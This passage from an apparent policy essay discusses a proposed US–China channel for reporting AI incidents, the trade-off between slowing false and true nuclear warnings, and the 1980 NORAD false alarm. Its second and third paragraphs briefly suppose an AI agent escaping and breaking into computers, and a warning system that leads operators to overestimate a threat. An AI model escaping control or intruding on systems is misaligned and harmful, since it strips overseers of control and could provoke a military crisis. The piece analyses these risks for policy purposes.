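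The two governments also have to decide what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He says both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

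Such a channel could help if an AI agent escaped and its victim mistook the intrusion for a deliberate attack. It would help much less if a warning system had gradually led its operators to overestimate a threat. The operators would not know they had an incident to report, and a government that did know might not want to reveal to its rival that its warning system was unreliable. China and the United States could still use the channel to explain a sudden alert after discovering that a software fault had caused it.

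### When caution delays a true warning

The main objection to all these safeguards is that anything that slows a false alarm may also slow a true one. How much this matters depends on what the government would do with the warning.

| Step | Cost if no attack is coming | Cost of not taking it if one is |
|---|---|---|
| Take another satellite image | One look lost elsewhere | Staff may miss the first clear sign |
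| Start bomber engines | Fuel, tired crews and a rival who may notice | The enemy may destroy bombers on the ground |
| Disperse nuclear weapons | The rival may disperse its own | Fewer weapons survive the attack |
| Launch missiles before impact | A nuclear war begins by mistake | Some missiles are lost, though others may survive to retaliate |

A warning office should need almost no evidence to take another picture but a great deal to recommend a launch. A delay that is harmless in one case could be disastrous in another, so slowing every decision equally would be a bad design. A government can also make waiting safer by keeping some of its weapons where a first strike can't destroy them, such as on submarines at sea.

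Some of these safeguards would also speed up a true warning. Random checks cover places where nobody expects trouble, which is where the United States failed to look before Pearl Harbor. An analyst who has to consider several explanations may notice sooner that the comfortable one doesn't fit the evidence. The Board complained in 1990 that American intelligence had been too slow to see a danger.

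The hardest cases are those in which minutes matter. On 3 June 1980, NORAD's all-clear came about a minute after Strategic Air Command had ordered its crews to start their engines. If the duty officer had waited for it, the bombers would never have gone on alert. But a missile from a nearby submarine might have arrived about eight minutes after launch, so if the attack had been real, the United States could have lost many of its bombers by waiting that extra minute.
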